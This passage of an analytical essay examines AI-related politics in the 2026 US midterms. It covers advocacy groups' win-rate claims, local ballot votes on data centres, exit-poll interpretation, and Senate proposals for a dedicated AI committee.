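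Another reason overall win rates are misleading is that a group can achieve an impressive record by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, advertised that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Newsweek's own statistic has a similar flaw. Newsweek classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the vote as AI "boosters". That would suggest voters punished boosters only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats, but most Republicans in Congress favoured data centres.

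### Why "11 for 11" proves little

The populist groups had the best record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, which Gage reports as "11 for 11". Both groups targeted Husted, so ten candidates lost in total. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

If each of the ten had a 90 per cent chance of losing without any AI advertising, all ten would lose about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each had a 70 per cent chance, the figure would be about 3 per cent. A supporter of the groups might use the second calculation to argue that so many defeats could hardly be luck.

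But both calculations assume that the races were independent, and they were not, because a national swing against Republicans hurts all ten targets at once. Suppose that before the election a Democratic landslide and an ordinary year were equally likely, and that each target had a 95 per cent chance of losing in a landslide and a 45 per cent chance in an ordinary year. Each one's overall chance of losing is still 70 per cent, but the chance that all ten lose is (0.95¹⁰ + 0.45¹⁰) ÷ 2, or about 30 per cent instead of 3. In a year already known to be a landslide, it would be about 60 per cent. These numbers are invented and the real chances are unknown, but a clean sweep is much less surprising when one cause affects every race.

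The groups also chose their targets, and a group that wants a reputation for defeating people has reason to pick those who look weak. A fairer test would be whether the targeted Republicans lost more ground than untargeted Republicans in similar districts.

The landslide cannot explain the tenth defeat. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Leading the Future supported, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. This is only one case, and Gomez might have lost even without Guardrails Alliance's involvement.

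Husted's defeat shows that an election result is a crude signal. In July he had co-sponsored a bill to protect children from companion chatbots, so the populist groups helped campaign against one of the few Republicans who had backed an AI safety bill. But their aim was to discredit industry money, and for that the money's reputation matters as much as the facts. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the test would be whether candidates with AI money lost and whether people clearly understood the money as a central reason. If politicians come to believe the "11 for 11" story, they may refuse the industry's help even though the story proves very little. The industry, for its part, can argue that losing in a landslide does not prove its money had no effect.

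### Local votes on data centres

The 41 local contests were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

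A result of 40 out of 41 does not mean that nearly everyone opposes data centres. Such votes tend to happen where a project or campaign already exists, so these places were not a random sample. The majorities could also have been moderate. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. If opinion were 70 to 30 everywhere, almost every measure would go against the developers.

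Data centres became a political issue quickly. Allaham and colleagues collected news articles about AI's risks from 2022 to late 2024, and few of them mentioned environmental harm. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) calls data centres practically a non-issue as late as 2025. Populists on the left and right took up data centres, but none of the three main coalitions made electricity bills or land use its chief concern.

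Local groups organised the opposition to data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) credits Black environmental organisers who had fought over pollution and utility costs for years. In rural Texas, people were angry about taxes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost about $3.3 billion. A campaigner in El Paso told Ruddock that rural residents connected the exemption with the closure of their schools.

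These groups had an advantage over people worried about extinction or biased software, because local and state bodies can refuse data centres or set conditions on them. A developer needs land, a great deal of electricity and water, and usually a zoning decision, so it must deal with these bodies repeatedly, whereas a company can release a new model without asking any town council. Opponents needed only a majority in one town and did not have to persuade Congress that AI was dangerous. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control among voters' concerns, and even Trump's December 2025 order had proposed leaving data-centre infrastructure to the states.

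Opposition to data centres then spread to state politics. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat elected governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia had also taken a hard line. Greg Abbott, the Republican Hinojosa defeated, and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

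This sequence fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, in which a new policy image and a friendly venue reinforce each other. AI companies had presented data centres as investment and progress. In focus groups that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described to a Newsweek panel, voters called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". But high prices may have made politicians receptive even without a campaign, and public opinion was unusually one-sided. It is unclear how much either side spent on the local measures, because the published totals cover spending on federal candidates.

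The votes were about more than electricity. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the same panel that people had reasonable objections to the facilities, but that wider anxiety about AI affected how they saw them. American critics of GM crops had to turn objections to corporate power into claims about toxicity because no agency would consider any other kind of objection. Someone who fears losing a job to AI is in a similar position, since several towns held votes on data centres but none holds a vote on automation.

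### What the exit poll measured

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Other polls seem to contradict this. An NBC poll in October found that 3 per cent considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, and in Buchanan's post-election survey AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

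The questions were different. A voter who rates each issue separately can call prices, health care and data centres all major factors, but a voter who must choose one will probably choose prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly concluded from its exit poll that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. The 56 per cent is good evidence that many people cared about data centres, but not that the issue decided the election.

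The figure is also weak evidence of which AI risk worried these voters. Reason describes the question as being about AI data centres, and voters' main concern about those was electricity prices. Some of the 56 per cent may therefore have been thinking of the cost of living rather than risks such as loss of control or discrimination.

Opposition to data centres was broad but did not always change votes. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the issue more where they expected to struggle.

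### Who would handle AI in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers, and AI quickly became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. According to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking them to consider a Senate select committee on AI (Hickenlooper, 2026).

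Senator Hickenlooper's letter indicates which concerns about AI had reached him. He mentions young people's careers, families' energy bills, farmers' water, concentrated wealth, war, terrorism and the chance of a catastrophe in the near future. He suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. He raises energy bills and water alongside catastrophic risk, although AI donors had given far less funding to work on those two issues. He does not mention discrimination or facial recognition, which had dominated the earliest AI bills.

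Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), the committee would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation while the Senate moved ahead with bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security. Van Hollen also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give Congress independent technical advice.

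Either new committee would have to coexist with those already working on AI. The Judiciary Committee had heard from the parents of children harmed by chatbots, and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee had proposed a bill on catastrophic risk. The leaders of existing committees have an obvious reason to object to a new one that could take over their subjects, staff and public attention. Both proposals seem designed to meet that objection. Hickenlooper says a select committee could "complement" the existing ones, and Van Hollen promises to strengthen their oversight because AI affects all of their work. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had already spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which would leave the work with the existing committees.

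The choice between existing committees and a dedicated one would affect which AI risks get hearings. Existing committees can examine different harms at the same time, such as electricity prices in one and children's chatbots in another, but each will tend to treat AI as part of its usual business. Loss of control over advanced AI has no established policy field, so a dedicated committee would do the most to bring it attention. But that committee would have a single calendar, and its chair would have to decide whether energy bills, jobs or catastrophe came first. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed.
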